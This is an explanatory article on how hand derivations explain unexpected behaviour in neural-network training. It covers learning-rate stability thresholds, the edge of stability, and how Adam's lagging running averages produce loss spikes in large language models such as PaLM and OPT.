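# Working out an AI system's mathematics by hand to explain an unexpected result

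## What training records show and what a derivation adds

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants. Its builders choose the form of the function and the rule a computer uses to adjust the constants, so they know every equation the system follows, but its behaviour still surprises them. For example, a training run breaks down after looking normal for weeks, or a finished model gives answers that nobody trained it to give. To look for the reason, they can read the log, where the software saved quantities that someone chose in advance to record while the system trained or ran. They can also work out a derivation on paper, which uses algebra to get from the system's known equations to a statement about how it must behave.

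In many complex systems, scientists have to infer the governing laws from observation. Deep learning's "equations of motion" are directly available, as Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, and researchers can record any internal value. They identify complexity as the obstacle, since billions of simple operations feed into one another and nobody can solve the whole system.

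### Parameters, loss and the training step

The adjustable constants are the network's parameters. During training, a computer runs the network on examples, calculates the loss (a single number that measures how wrong the outputs are) and changes the parameters slightly to reduce it. When the finished model runs, it takes in text and produces text, but its parameters stay the same. An unexpected result can therefore come from the rule that changed the parameters or from the function that the parameters now define, and a derivation starts from a different equation in each case.

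To know which way to move a parameter, the computer needs the slope of the loss, that is, how much the loss rises or falls when that parameter changes a little. The list of all these slopes is the gradient. The simplest training rule, gradient descent, is

new θ = old θ − η × gradient,

where θ stands for a parameter and η, the learning rate, sets how far each step goes. If the slope is 3 and the learning rate 0.01, the parameter goes down by 0.03. Large models mostly train with Adam, an elaboration of this rule which divides a running average of gradients by the root of a running average of their squares.

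Curvature is the rate at which slopes change as the parameters move. It is low in a wide, shallow bowl and high in a narrow one. With many parameters, the curvature depends on the direction, and a table of second derivatives called the Hessian contains this information. The Hessian's eigenvectors are directions that do not interfere with one another, and each one's eigenvalue is the curvature along it.

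Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), holds a list of numbers for each token, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into the current one. The model computes a score for every earlier token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1 by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The model then uses these weights to take a weighted average of information from those tokens. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the weights, because the extra factor cancels in the division, and hand derivations use small facts of this kind.

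### What a log leaves out

*K2-V2* (2025) describes an openly documented language model whose developers monitored three signals during training: jumps in the loss, the size of the gradient and the size of the parameters. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes further training of DeepSeek's V4 models. Every 500 steps, the developers logged loss, gradient size, counts of invalid numbers, hardware use and a few measures of the abilities they cared about. Many teams also save samples of what the model writes.

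A training record contains only the quantities someone chose beforehand, and nobody can record everything. One copy of seven billion parameters at two bytes each fills 14 gigabytes, and a long run has hundreds of thousands of steps, so saving a copy at every step is impractical. Some quantities, such as curvature, also take a lot of computation. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* why curvature is almost always missing. The standard method can need hundreds of passes, and the fast attention code used in large runs typically doesn't support second derivatives. Most studies of curvature have therefore stopped at models of around ten million parameters.

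Averaging can also hide abrupt changes. The logged loss is a mean over thousands of examples, so if the losses on individual examples drop abruptly at different times, the mean falls gradually. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, trained a transformer of nine million parameters to add three-digit numbers and looked for the moment at which it learned to carry a 1. They first grouped the output digits by the shape of their individual loss curves, but only 51% of the digits in the best group involved a carry. When they split each change in loss according to the direction in which the parameters had moved and grouped the digits again, the best group had 97%. The model had learned to carry in a distinct event that was not visible in the average loss or the loss on single digits. Their largest model had 40 million parameters, and the method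 needs frequent saved copies of the model, so it is not easy to apply to large training runs.

A plainer technique, tracking the loss on individual tokens, gives evidence at larger scale. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for more than 110 runs, with models of up to six billion parameters. A typical token's loss stays on a plateau, drops within a short interval and settles on a lower plateau, while the average over all tokens follows a smooth curve. *Training Deep Visual Networks Beyond Loss and Accuracy* (La, Ugail and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that an image classifier's accuracy can level off while its layers are still changing. This evidence is weaker because each of the nine set-ups was run only once.

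Logging more quantities during training helps if they are the right ones. Many large transformers contain "experts", parallel sub-networks among which a small component called a router distributes the tokens. In the pre-training run that *No Second Run* (2026) describes, a measure of how unevenly one layer loaded its experts rose sharply between about 2.2 and 6 trillion tokens, well before the model's test scores flattened. But an internal measure can also mislead. Some teams monitor how similar the router's parameters for different experts are, on the theory that growing similarity means the experts are becoming redundant. *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows algebraically that similarity can rise without changing the routing. Adding the same vector to the router's parameters for every expert can increase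 their similarity, but it changes every expert's score for a given token by the same amount. Softmax cancels that change, so each token goes to the same experts as before. Published models also support this result. The router similarity is about 0 in OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and about 0.5 in Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, but routing probabilities are as evenly spread in one as in the other.

### The steps of the practice

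An investigator who wants to explain an anomaly by derivation goes through roughly these steps, often with detours.

1. State the anomaly as a measurable fact, including its size.
2. Write down the exact rule: the update rule if the trouble arose in training, the output formula if it concerns a finished model.
3. Drop terms until the algebra is manageable, and say which terms went and why they ought to be small.
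4. Derive a consequence that nobody has measured yet.
5. Measure it.
6. Change the suspected cause and leave everything else alone. This is an intervention, and the result should change in the way the algebra requires.

The smallest useful example is a toy model, a version of the system small enough to solve exactly, with one parameter θ. Suppose its loss is (λ/2)θ², a parabola with curvature λ and its lowest point at θ = 0. Someone trains it by gradient descent and finds that the loss goes up at every step, which is odd because every step moves θ in the downhill direction.

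The slope of (λ/2)θ² is λθ. Putting it into the update rule gives

new θ = θ − ηλθ = (1 − ηλ)θ.

The derivation drops no terms because the loss is exactly quadratic. Each step multiplies θ by the same factor, 1 − ηλ, so after t steps θ equals (1 − ηλ)ᵗ times its starting value. θ shrinks towards the minimum when the factor lies between −1 and 1, which for positive η means η < 2/λ. When η is above 2/λ, the factor is below −1, and each step moves θ past the minimum to a point with higher loss on the other side.

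If λ = 1 and η = 2.1, the factor is −1.1. After 50 steps, θ is about 117 times as far from the minimum as at the start, and the loss, which is proportional to θ², is nearly 14,000 times as large.

A log of this run shows the loss rising by 21% a step, which could also happen because of a bug or corrupted data. The algebra shows that the loss grows because the steps overshoot, that this happens when the learning rate is above 2/λ, and that a rate below this threshold fixes it. It also has consequences that the loss log cannot contain, which anyone can check in a minute. The sign of θ must alternate, but the log doesn't show this because the loss depends on θ². At η = 2 exactly, θ must alternate forever between two values while the loss stays constant, and at η = 1.9 the loss must fall by 19% a step.

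An investigator who skips the algebra might try a common remedy, capping the size of the gradient. A cap of 1 stops the explosion but leaves its cause in place, and θ then bounces indefinitely between values near 1 and −1 without reaching the minimum.

### From one parameter to a network

When a quadratic loss has many parameters, gradient descent behaves like a separate one-parameter problem along each eigenvector of the Hessian, so the direction with the highest curvature limits the learning rate. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, illustrate this with curvatures of 20 and 1, which give a learning rate threshold of 2/20 = 0.1. At a learning rate of 0.09, both directions converge. At 0.11, the steeper direction diverges because each step multiplies the distance from the minimum along it by −1.2.

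This may not show in the loss for some time. Suppose the second case starts at 0.01 along the steep direction and 10 along the shallow one. The run is unstable from the first step, but the total loss falls for 17 steps, from 50 to about 1.4, because the shallow direction is improving. After that, the loss grows without limit.

Cohen and colleagues found the same delay in a real network. They trained a small image classifier on 5,000 pictures at a learning rate of 0.01, using all the pictures at every step, and measured the curvature during training. When the curvature rose to the threshold of 2/0.01 = 200, the parameters began to swing back and forth along the steepest direction, wider each time, as the algebra requires. The loss kept falling smoothly and didn't jump until about 215 steps after the curvature reached the threshold.

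After that, the curvature hovered at or just above 200 and the loss kept falling, though unevenly, whereas the quadratic approximation predicted that training would diverge. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) also notes that large-scale training often crosses the threshold without becoming unstable. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024), building on earlier work by Damian, explains this with a term that the quadratic approximation drops. Let the parameters sit at distance x from the valley floor along the steepest direction. The main part of the gradient there is proportional to x, so it changes sign with every swing and averages out. The next term is ½x² times the slope of the curvature. Because x² is positive on both sides of the valley, this term always pushes towards lower curvature. Wide swings therefore flatten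 the valley until the swings shrink, and then the curvature slowly rises again.

So the threshold also applies to real networks, although what happens beyond it is different. It changes with the training method, and the new value can be derived algebraically. With momentum, which carries over a fraction β of the previous step, the limit becomes (2 + 2β)/η. For Adam with weight decay (a steady shrinking of the parameters, of strength γ), Kalra and colleagues derive (2/η − γ)(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁), where β₁ is Adam's momentum setting and the limit applies to the curvature after Adam's rescaling. However, when each step uses only a random batch of examples, as in nearly all real training, the curvature does not settle at 2/η, though learning rate and batch size still strongly influence it.

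The formula also gives a practical way to log curvature, which had previously taken too much computation. If a step fails once η exceeds 2 divided by the curvature, the curvature can be calculated from the η at which steps begin to fail. Kalra and colleagues scale the update that training is about to make until they find the learning rate at which the loss stops falling, then divide 2 by that rate. This takes five or six forward passes, which are runs of the model without any gradient calculation. The method measures curvature along the update, which for plain gradient descent cannot exceed the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. They used it to show curvature rising during the training of OLMo-2, a seven-billion-parameter model, the first such demonstration at that size.

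### Probes and trial and error

Besides reading training logs or deriving the mathematics, researchers can use a statistical probe. They search the numbers inside a trained model for patterns that correlate with something meaningful, for instance by fitting a small classifier that guesses a word's grammatical role from them. This can find things that nobody would have thought to derive, but such patterns are easy to find. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, point out that two popular interpretation methods give plausible-looking results even on networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. They want researchers to treat such findings as hypotheses and test them on data where the supposed mechanism still applies but the easy shortcuts do not.

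Most of the field's training methods came from trial and error, as Simon and colleagues concede, and it often works. Marin, an open project for training language models, describes an example in the retrospective on its 32-billion-parameter model. When the loss kept spiking, the team tightened the cap on the gradient, then capped the updates, skipped suspicious steps and swapped the optimizer, logging more measurements as they went. None of these changes fixed the problem. The team then changed the attention layers to normalise the vectors used to compute the attention scores, which fixed it immediately. Reports from other laboratories had suggested that this might work, but the team had not calculated how far the run was from the limit of stability or how much margin the change would add.

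### What a derivation has to get right

A derivation with correct algebra can still be the wrong explanation, because the dropped terms may have mattered or something else may have caused the anomaly. It should therefore also predict a consequence that nobody has yet looked at. Huang and colleagues began from a known fault in low-precision attention code, which adds a small error to the parameters at every step, and worked out what effect it should leave. If the errors share a consistent bias, that part grows in proportion to the number of steps n, while the random remainder grows only like √n. After 10,000 steps the bias has grown 10,000-fold and the noise about 100-fold. The accumulated changes to the parameters should then line up along a few directions, and this alignment can be computed. The researchers deliberately introduced the fault into an eight-billion-parameter model. In one run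 the alignment departed from normal about 4,000 steps before the loss began to rise, while loss and gradient size were both still falling. They had made the fault artificially severe, so the length of the warning in an ordinary run is uncertain.

A derivation should also predict the size of an effect correctly. "Too high a learning rate makes training unstable" predicts only the direction, and almost any explanation of training would imply it. A prediction that the curvature will level off at 200 for one learning rate and at 300 for another is much easier to refute. Cohen and Damian's group test their equations for the averaged path of training in this way. The equations numerically reproduce the smoothed loss curves of several practical networks, which is reassuring because the group derived them informally. So far this result covers only training that uses all the data at every step.

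A measurement can decide between two explanations only if they predict different results. In the 2021 experiments, Cohen and colleagues cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through a run, after the curvature had levelled off. The curvature immediately began to climb again and stopped only at the new threshold. If it had levelled off because the network had reached a natural ceiling, the cut should have made no difference.

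In their study of token losses, Wang and colleagues compared three explanations for why the average loss of language models falls along a power law. The pattern might come from the optimizer and its noise, from every token's loss following its own power law, or from different tokens becoming learnable at different times. Runs with different random seeds learned the same tokens at nearly the same times, which counts against optimizer noise. The losses of individual tokens fell in steps, which rules out the second explanation. To support the third, they showed that the measured learning times, combined with one shape of drop shared by all tokens, reproduce the slope of the overall curve. They then gave more weight to training text whose tokens were about to become learnable, and the loss fell 11% faster.

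The learning times in that account are still measurements, fitted token by token. Biderman and colleagues warn that, in general, a curve fitted to past runs can predict the next run without anyone knowing what drives the curve. Wang and colleagues trace the curve back to the order in which tokens become learnable, but they explain that order with an argument about the structure of language and do not derive it from the update rule.

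## Sudden jumps in loss: solved small models and records of large runs

Google's engineers saw the loss jump repeatedly while training PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters. *COPUS* (2026), a paper about batch sizes, reports roughly 20 of these spikes. The engineers restarted from a copy of the model saved about 100 steps before the jump and skipped 200 to 500 batches of training text, and the spike did not come back. The model later trained on the skipped batches without trouble, so bad text alone doesn't explain the spikes. In *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning*, Molybog, Albert and colleagues (2023) conclude that a spike occurs only when a particular batch coincides with a particular state of the training run, and they try to identify that state.

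*OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) summarises the public logbook of a 175-billion-parameter model that Meta trained at about the same time. When the loss diverged, the team used a different cure, lowering the learning rate and restarting from an earlier copy of the model. Early in the run, lowering the cap on the gradient from 1.0 to 0.3 also helped. At those times when the loss diverged, the activations (the numbers a layer passes on) tended to grow sharply in the last layer, and the loss scalar tended to fall to 0. The software multiplies the loss by this scalar so that tiny gradients are not rounded to zero in 16-bit arithmetic, and lowers the scalar when numbers overflow. The team learned to restart from points where the scalar was still at least 1 and after which the activations would shrink.

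A lower learning rate changes every later step, so the OPT record can't show whether a particular batch set off a divergence. Google's procedure comes closer to an experiment, because Google trained the model on the suspect batches a second time. Still, the data had some influence on OPT. In trials of models with 1.3 billion parameters, some text collections tended to make the gradient jump, so Meta left them out.

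Some later teams have automated the skipping. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), which describes the 300-billion-parameter model Ling, also attributes spikes to an interaction between the data and the state of the optimizer. When the training software detects a spike, it cancels the update and puts the same text back into a random later batch.

### Adam's update rule

Molybog and colleagues looked for the dangerous state in the two running averages that Adam keeps for each parameter. If g is the parameter's current gradient, one step is

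new m = β₁ × old m + (1 − β₁) × g

new v = β₂ × old v + (1 − β₂) × g²

new θ = old θ − η × m / (√v + ε).

Here m is a running average of the gradient, and v is a running average of its square. β₁ and β₂ set how many recent steps each average mainly reflects, roughly 1/(1 − β). That is 10 steps for the usual β₁ of 0.9, 20 steps for a β₂ of 0.95 and 1,000 steps for a β₂ of 0.999. The constant ε, usually 10⁻⁸, prevents division by zero. Adam also corrects both averages for having started at zero, which matters only early in training.

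If every gradient becomes 1,000 times larger, m and √v both grow by a factor of 1,000, so the update m/√v stays the same as long as ε is negligible. The size of the update therefore depends mostly on how well successive gradients agree, and Molybog and colleagues worked out how it depends on that agreement.

### Bell curves and humps

Suppose a parameter's gradient g is the same at every step. Then m settles at g and √v at the absolute value of g, so the update is 1 or −1. Now suppose a coin flip sets the gradient to +1 or −1 at each step. Its square is always 1, so v is 1, but the positive and negative gradients largely cancel in m. The standard deviation of m is √((1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁)), which is 0.23 for β₁ = 0.9. Since m adds up many independent contributions, its values across the thousands of parameters in a layer form a bell curve around zero.

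A histogram of a layer's updates should show whether its successive gradients are independent. It forms a single bell curve if they are, and two humps if the gradients repeat, one for the parameters moving up and one for those moving down. Molybog and colleagues derive both shapes from one model, in which each gradient is the sum of a fixed part and a random part. The humps separate as the fixed part becomes larger relative to the random part.

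The paper puts the humps at ±β₁/√β₂, or about ±0.92 for its settings, because it treats the weights on past gradients as adding up to β₁ in m and β₂ in v. In standard Adam the weights are (1 − β), (1 − β)β, (1 − β)β² and so on, which add up to 1, so the humps belong at ±1. The paper's printed update rule also gives 1 once the start-up correction has faded. The argument still holds, because it depends on updates being about full size and keeping their sign, which an 8% shift in the humps doesn't affect.

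The group could look for the two shapes in four training runs, all of which used β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.95 and ε = 10⁻⁸.

| Parameters | Layers | Batch size | Learning rate (about) | Behaviour of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 32 | 2,048 | 10⁻⁴ | no explosive spikes |
| 30 billion | 36 | 8,192 | 10⁻⁴ | no explosive spikes |
| 65 billion | 80 | 8,192 | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | moderate instability |
| 546 billion | 108 | 65,536 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | prominent spikes |

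During healthy training, the histograms were bell curves with strikingly similar shapes across models and steps. When the loss stalled or diverged, some layers' histograms had two humps. Most layers in the same snapshots still had a bell curve, but in the larger models the number of layers with two-humped histograms grew as training went on. The group found no two-humped histograms in the runs with 7 and 30 billion parameters, which had no spikes.

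The group could not have seen any of this from the loss or the overall gradient size, and the derivation gave them a reason to plot the updates. However, four runs are little evidence about the cause. Depth and batch size mostly rise with the number of parameters, so comparing the runs cannot separate the effects of the three.

### From small gradients to a spike

The constant ε matters more than its small size suggests. In the 546-billion-parameter run, the gradients of the early layers were orders of magnitude smaller than those of later layers, and four layers had gradients whose total size was well below 10⁻⁸. For such a layer, ε dominates the denominator of the update m/(√v + ε), so the update shrinks to almost nothing.

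Molybog and colleagues then reconstruct how a spike develops. An early layer learns useful features, its gradients shrink below ε, and its parameters almost stop changing. With the parameters nearly fixed and little random noise from the huge batches, the layer gets nearly the same gradient at every step. The distribution of m/√v therefore drifts towards two peaks at ±1, but ε keeps the actual updates close to zero. Meanwhile the later layers keep changing. Eventually a batch arrives for which the old features no longer suit the rest of the network, and the early layer's gradient rises above ε.

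Adam can respond abruptly to a larger gradient. If a parameter's gradient has long been 10⁻¹⁰, its update is about 0.01. If one batch then produces a gradient of 10⁻⁷, m rises to about 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ and √v to about 2.2 × 10⁻⁸, and the update becomes 0.31, about 30 times larger in a single step. If the larger gradient persists, the update climbs towards 0.9. A whole layer that had barely moved now moves at nearly full speed, which disturbs the network and makes the next gradient larger still. Eventually the gradients vary so much that they are no longer correlated, the bell curve returns and training recovers. The recorded gradients fit this order of events, since those of the early layers rose one step before the loss did.

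Whether coordinated steps of full size can raise the loss depends on the curvature. To second order, a step changes the loss by

−η × (gradient · update) + ½η² × (curvature along the update) × (length of the update)².

If each of n parameters moves by η against the sign of its own gradient, the first term is −ηn times the mean absolute gradient, and the second is ½η²n times the curvature λ. The loss falls only if

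η < 2 × (mean absolute gradient) / λ.

For plain gradient descent, the limit on the learning rate is 2/λ regardless of gradient size, because the steps shrink with the gradient. Adam's full-size steps don't, so a layer with tiny gradients remains stable under them only where the loss is extremely flat. With a mean gradient of 10⁻⁸ and the largest run's learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, λ must be below 0.001.

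Molybog and colleagues go further and conclude that the safe learning rate falls as 1/n. They derive this by treating the Hessian as the square of a random matrix, but they note that even simple models' Hessians depart from such idealised matrices, so the 1/n is little more than a guess. They also rely on a claim that a random vector is almost perpendicular to the vector of its signs. This is wrong for vectors with normally distributed entries, where the cosine of the angle is √(2/π), about 0.8. The coordinated step therefore does point downhill, and if it raises the loss, it does so because it is too large.

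This account explains the puzzle from PaLM. The skipped batch contained the large gradient that would have started the chain reaction. If the same batch arrives when the layer's ratio follows a bell curve, the gradient may jump without causing a spike, and Molybog and colleagues did see such jumps. They also report that skipping works well only early in training, because more and more layers fall below ε later. They do not explain why the loss sometimes fails to come back down.

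### The missing comparison

Meta had no run without Adam, which it would need to show that Adam caused the jumps in loss. Molybog and colleagues argue that Adam was the only element common to all the large unstable runs, but PaLM used a modified Adafactor, a relative of Adam that also divides by a running average of squared gradients. They recommend repeating the training with another algorithm, such as stochastic gradient descent (gradient descent on random batches). The OPT team had tried switching to stochastic gradient descent partway through training, but progress quickly stalled and they switched back.

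The Marin project came closer to such a test. When spikes overwhelmed its 32-billion-parameter run at 80,000 steps, the team first rebuilt the optimizer's saved averages. The gradients were steady for a few thousand steps, and then the spikes returned. Next, the team replaced Adam with Muon, a newer optimizer that does not divide by an average of squared gradients. According to Marin's running notes, this looked great at first, but the bad jump came a little later and the loss then began to climb. A change to attention finally ended the spikes, though it raised the loss at first, and the loss took about 10 billion tokens to recover.

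Marin therefore attributes the fault to the attention layers rather than the optimizer's state. This is only weak evidence against Adam as a complete explanation, because Muon started from a model that had already run into trouble under Adam, some parameters stayed on Adam, and the team had no time to tune the new settings.

### A spike with one parameter

In *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reduced the problem to one parameter, with no attention layers or batches. They used Adam to minimise ½θ², a parabola with curvature 1, on which gradient descent converges at any learning rate below 2. Adam's learning rate was far smaller, but after falling steadily for hundreds of steps, the loss shot up.

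The explanation begins by holding v fixed for a moment. Let s = η/√v, the factor by which Adam multiplies m (ε is negligible here). With curvature λ the gradient is λθ, so the rule becomes

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − s × mₜ, where mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)λθₜ.

The step before it gives s × mₜ₋₁ = θₜ₋₁ − θₜ. Substituting this removes the momentum and leaves an equation in θ alone:

θₜ₊₁ = [1 + β₁ − s(1 − β₁)λ] θₜ − β₁θₜ₋₁.

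On the border between shrinking and growing, θ jumps back and forth between two opposite values of constant size. Setting θₜ₋₁ = −1, θₜ = 1 and θₜ₊₁ = −1 gives

sλ = 2(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁).

The stability limit is 2(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁), which is 2 for β₁ = 0, as in gradient descent without momentum, and 38 for β₁ = 0.9. Momentum raises the limit because gradients that alternate in sign nearly cancel in the average m, which for β₁ = 0.9 is one nineteenth the size of the current gradient. Bai and colleagues also prove that the equation is stable below this limit when the curvature is positive.

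They then measured η/√v when the loss began to jump, for a range of learning rates. Each time, it was at or very close to 38.

With η = 0.01 and λ = 1, the jump should come once √v falls below 0.01/38, or about 0.00026. Early in the run, √v is much larger and Adam behaves well, so there is no sign of the coming jump. As θ approaches the minimum, the gradient shrinks, so v shrinks and s grows until the steps overshoot. A smaller learning rate only delays the jump. At η = 0.001, it comes when √v reaches about 0.000026.

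### Why the squared average responds late

Crossing the threshold does not have to cause a large spike, because once θ starts to grow, its gradient grows too, which should raise v and bring s back down. But v consists almost entirely of old gradients, so this correction comes late.

The algebra shows how old the gradient information in √v is. Over nearly the whole stable range of s, the solution of the equation for θ oscillates within an envelope that is multiplied by √β₁, or 0.949, at each step. But √v keeps at least √β₂ of its value at each step, which is 0.995 when β₂ is 0.99. In 100 steps the gradient can fall about 190-fold, while √v falls at most 1.7-fold. The current gradient is therefore tiny compared with √v when the instability begins, and it has to grow a great deal before it affects the average.

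Bai and colleagues recorded this in a run with β₂ = 0.99. The run crossed the threshold at step 782, and v kept falling until step 845, at almost exactly the rate it would have fallen with no new gradients. If v falls at that rate for 63 steps, √v shrinks enough to raise s from 38 to about 52. At s = 52, each step multiplies θ by about −3.

With β₁ = 0.6 and β₂ = 0.5, the influence of old gradients on v fades within a few steps, and the same experiment produced small, steady oscillations near the threshold and no spike. So the length of the lag determines whether a spike or steady oscillations occur. Decaying the learning rate during training, a common precaution, does not remove the danger. Bai and colleagues prove that if the rate falls as 1/tᵃ, where t is the step number and 0 < a < 1, Adam without momentum still becomes unstable when β₂ is close enough to 1.

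The threshold calculation holds v fixed, although the spike happens only because v changes. Bai and colleagues justify this by arguing that v changes slowly compared with θ. Earlier measurements in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) support them. In that study, image classifiers were trained with Adam, using all the data at each step, and the highest curvature after Adam's rescaling was tracked. It rose to 38/η, the threshold for Adam with v frozen, and stayed near it, even with a β₂ of 0.9, at which v changes quickly.

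Fong and Yang (2026), in *Adam at the Edge of Stability*, have since dropped the assumption for simple quadratics while keeping the momentum. On a scale where the frozen threshold is 2, they prove that Adam at its usual settings can't remain below about 1.99 indefinitely, because the shrinking gradients always push it back up. Above the threshold, θ usually grows until v brings the system back, but from some starting points θ keeps shrinking even though the frozen calculation implies that it should grow. The frozen threshold is thus a very good approximation for one parameter, with some exceptions caused by momentum.

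### An early warning, and tests on transformers

Since the loss of a network with many parameters can go on falling after the highest curvature has passed the threshold, Bai and colleagues propose watching the curvature along the gradient instead. For gradient descent, a step changes the loss by approximately

−η‖g‖² + ½η² gᵀHg,

where H is the Hessian and ‖g‖ the length of the gradient. This is positive when gᵀHg/‖g‖² exceeds 2/η. For Adam they put a rescaled Hessian in place of H, dividing each row by that parameter's √v + ε and multiplying everything by (1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁) for the momentum.

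In a small network that learned a sum of two sine waves, the highest rescaled curvature passed the threshold at ten steps, but the loss spiked only seven times, always at steps where the curvature along the gradient had also passed it. In another small network, the highest curvature passed the threshold at step 179 and the curvature along the gradient passed it at step 184, when the loss jumped. The curvature along Adam's update passed it only after that. The low-compute method of Kalra and colleagues measures curvature along the update, so its signal may come too late to serve as a warning.

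The group then trained a transformer with about 10 million parameters, and its loss spiked seven times. Before each spike, v in the embedding layer (which turns tokens into lists of numbers) and in parts of the attention layers was multiplied by 0.999003 at each step. An average that receives no new gradients is multiplied by β₂, which was 0.999. The derivation had already given this rate, but explanations based on bad data or sharp curvature give no reason to expect it.

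Random batches made the warning signal noisy, so the group used the lowest of three consecutive values, and this minimum matched all seven spikes. But one of the three values comes from the following step, so the measure confirms that a spike is starting rather than forecasting it.

Retraining the model with a β₂ of 0.9 reduced the spikes. Lowering β₂ also made them rarer in a language model with 187 million parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens of ordinary text. The group examined one of that model's spikes closely and found that the gradients of some layers shrank beforehand, as they had in Meta's run. Tracking curvature this way takes too much computation to be used yet on models much above 200 million parameters.

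Only some spikes do harm. Bai and colleagues trained a small transformer on 1,800 examples and tested it on 200 others. The test loss fell quickly after some spikes and stopped improving after others, and in the worst cases neither the training loss nor the test loss recovered. The warning quantity passed the threshold every time, so an engineer can't use it to decide whether to step in.

### The same lag in larger models

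Other researchers had already found that v responds late in models that learn to match pictures with captions. *Stable and low-precision training for large-scale vision-language models* (2023) describes a simple check for this, the square root of the average of g²/v over a layer's parameters. This value is about 1 when v is up to date and much larger when v is too small. In the layer that first processes the image, it jumped one to eight steps before 28 of 30 loss spikes. The probability of a spike following that closely by chance was 1%. In the other transformer layers, the value had no such relation to loss spikes. Marin's team similarly found that unusually large updates always came before their loss spikes.

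With a lower β₂, v adjusts faster to a sudden large gradient. If a parameter's gradients have had size 1 for a long time and the next one has size 10, then with β₂ = 0.999, v rises from 1 to 1.099, and the gradient divided by √v is 9.5. With β₂ = 0.9, v rises to 10.9 and the result is 3.0. In the picture-caption models, lowering β₂ removed the spikes, but lowering it too far slowed learning. Dividing a layer's learning rate by the warning number whenever it exceeded 1 also removed the spikes, and produced more accurate models than capping the gradient did. Marin's cap on updates had at most softened its spikes.

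*COPUS* describes a case in which the engineers cause the lag themselves. When they increase the batch size during training, they also raise the learning rate, but v still reflects the old gradients. The updates are too large until v catches up, and the loss spikes for a few steps.

In the picture-caption models, an outside cause such as an unusual batch may change the gradient, and the step is then too large because v responds late. Bai and colleagues' one-parameter model has no outside cause, and its gradient grows because the steps already overshoot. PaLM's jumps in loss fit an outside cause better, because a one-parameter quadratic has no batches and so can't by itself explain why skipping some of them would help.

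### Where the two derivations disagree

The account from Molybog and colleagues at Meta and the one from Bai and colleagues both begin with fading gradients in early layers and out-of-date running averages. The first then requires gradients to agree from step to step, whereas in the second, overshooting makes them reverse at every step. Fong and Yang have observed such reversals in several kinds of network, including the language model GPT-2 medium.

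In the histograms from Meta's runs, some layers have humps where the ratio m/√v is near ±1. Such humps require gradients that keep their sign. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, gradients that reverse at every step can't give a ratio larger than about 0.45 in magnitude, however fast they grow, because m never exceeds a tenth of the current gradient and √v is always at least 0.22 of it. The layers with humps were therefore not overshooting at the time of the snapshot, though they may have started once the spike was under way, and other layers may have been overshooting already.

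The two groups also give opposite advice about ε. Molybog and colleagues suggest lowering it, so that layers with small gradients keep moving and their gradients keep varying. Bai and colleagues raised it to 0.1 at the onset of a spike in a small network, and the spike disappeared. Their algebra explains why, because Adam's full multiplier, η/(√v + ε), can never exceed η/ε. In the one-parameter example with η = 0.01, any ε above 0.00026 keeps the multiplier under 38, while the default of 10⁻⁸ makes no difference. Neither group tried the other's remedy on a large model. Meta's evidence for its own remedy is also limited, since early experiments showed only that lowering ε or resetting the averages when the humps began to form could prevent them.

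Both groups recommend lower values of β₂, but Molybog and colleagues wrongly write that a smaller β averages gradients over more steps, when it averages over fewer. A low β₂ is also not enough to prevent instability. OPT-175B and the 546-billion-parameter model were both unstable when trained with 0.95, a value that Bai and colleagues approve of. The lag at 0.95 is much shorter than at 0.999, so either something else caused those instabilities or the shorter lag was still too long for models of that size.

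The evidence on batch size is also mixed. Molybog and colleagues expect smaller batches to make spikes rarer, because noisier gradients are less correlated, and the picture-caption models did spike more often with larger batches. But *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports that spikes came earlier with smaller batches in a model trained on chemical data. Its developers couldn't trace the spikes to particular data either. They stopped the spikes by moving the normalisation step inside each layer and lowering β₂, but they made both changes together, so the result doesn't show which of them worked.

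### Curvature that rises as the loss falls

Li, Xu and Zhang proposed a rival explanation in 2025 that does not depend on a flaw in Adam. They suggested that regions of lower loss are also more sharply curved. As training lowered the loss, it would then move into increasingly narrow valleys until its steps were too large for them, and the loss would jump.

This is not necessary for a spike, since Adam fails on the parabola even though the parabola's curvature is 1 everywhere. In the small networks that Bai and colleagues examined, the optimizer was responsible for the spikes. The curvature of the loss itself soon levelled off or stayed below 2/η, while the rescaled curvature kept rising because v was shrinking.

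Curvature can also produce spikes without Adam. In the sine-wave experiment, Bai and colleagues also trained the same network with plain gradient descent, and the loss spiked twice. Gradient descent has no v that could lag, so the curvature along its path must have risen. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives an even smaller example, in which gradient descent adjusts two numbers until their product matches a target. The curvature at the bottom of the loss valley is the sum of their squares, so it varies along the valley. When gradient descent starts at a steep point with a learning rate of 0.95, the loss rises tenfold within two steps. The two numbers then settle in a flatter part of the valley, where the curvature is 2.01, just below the limit of 2/0.95 ≈ 2.11.

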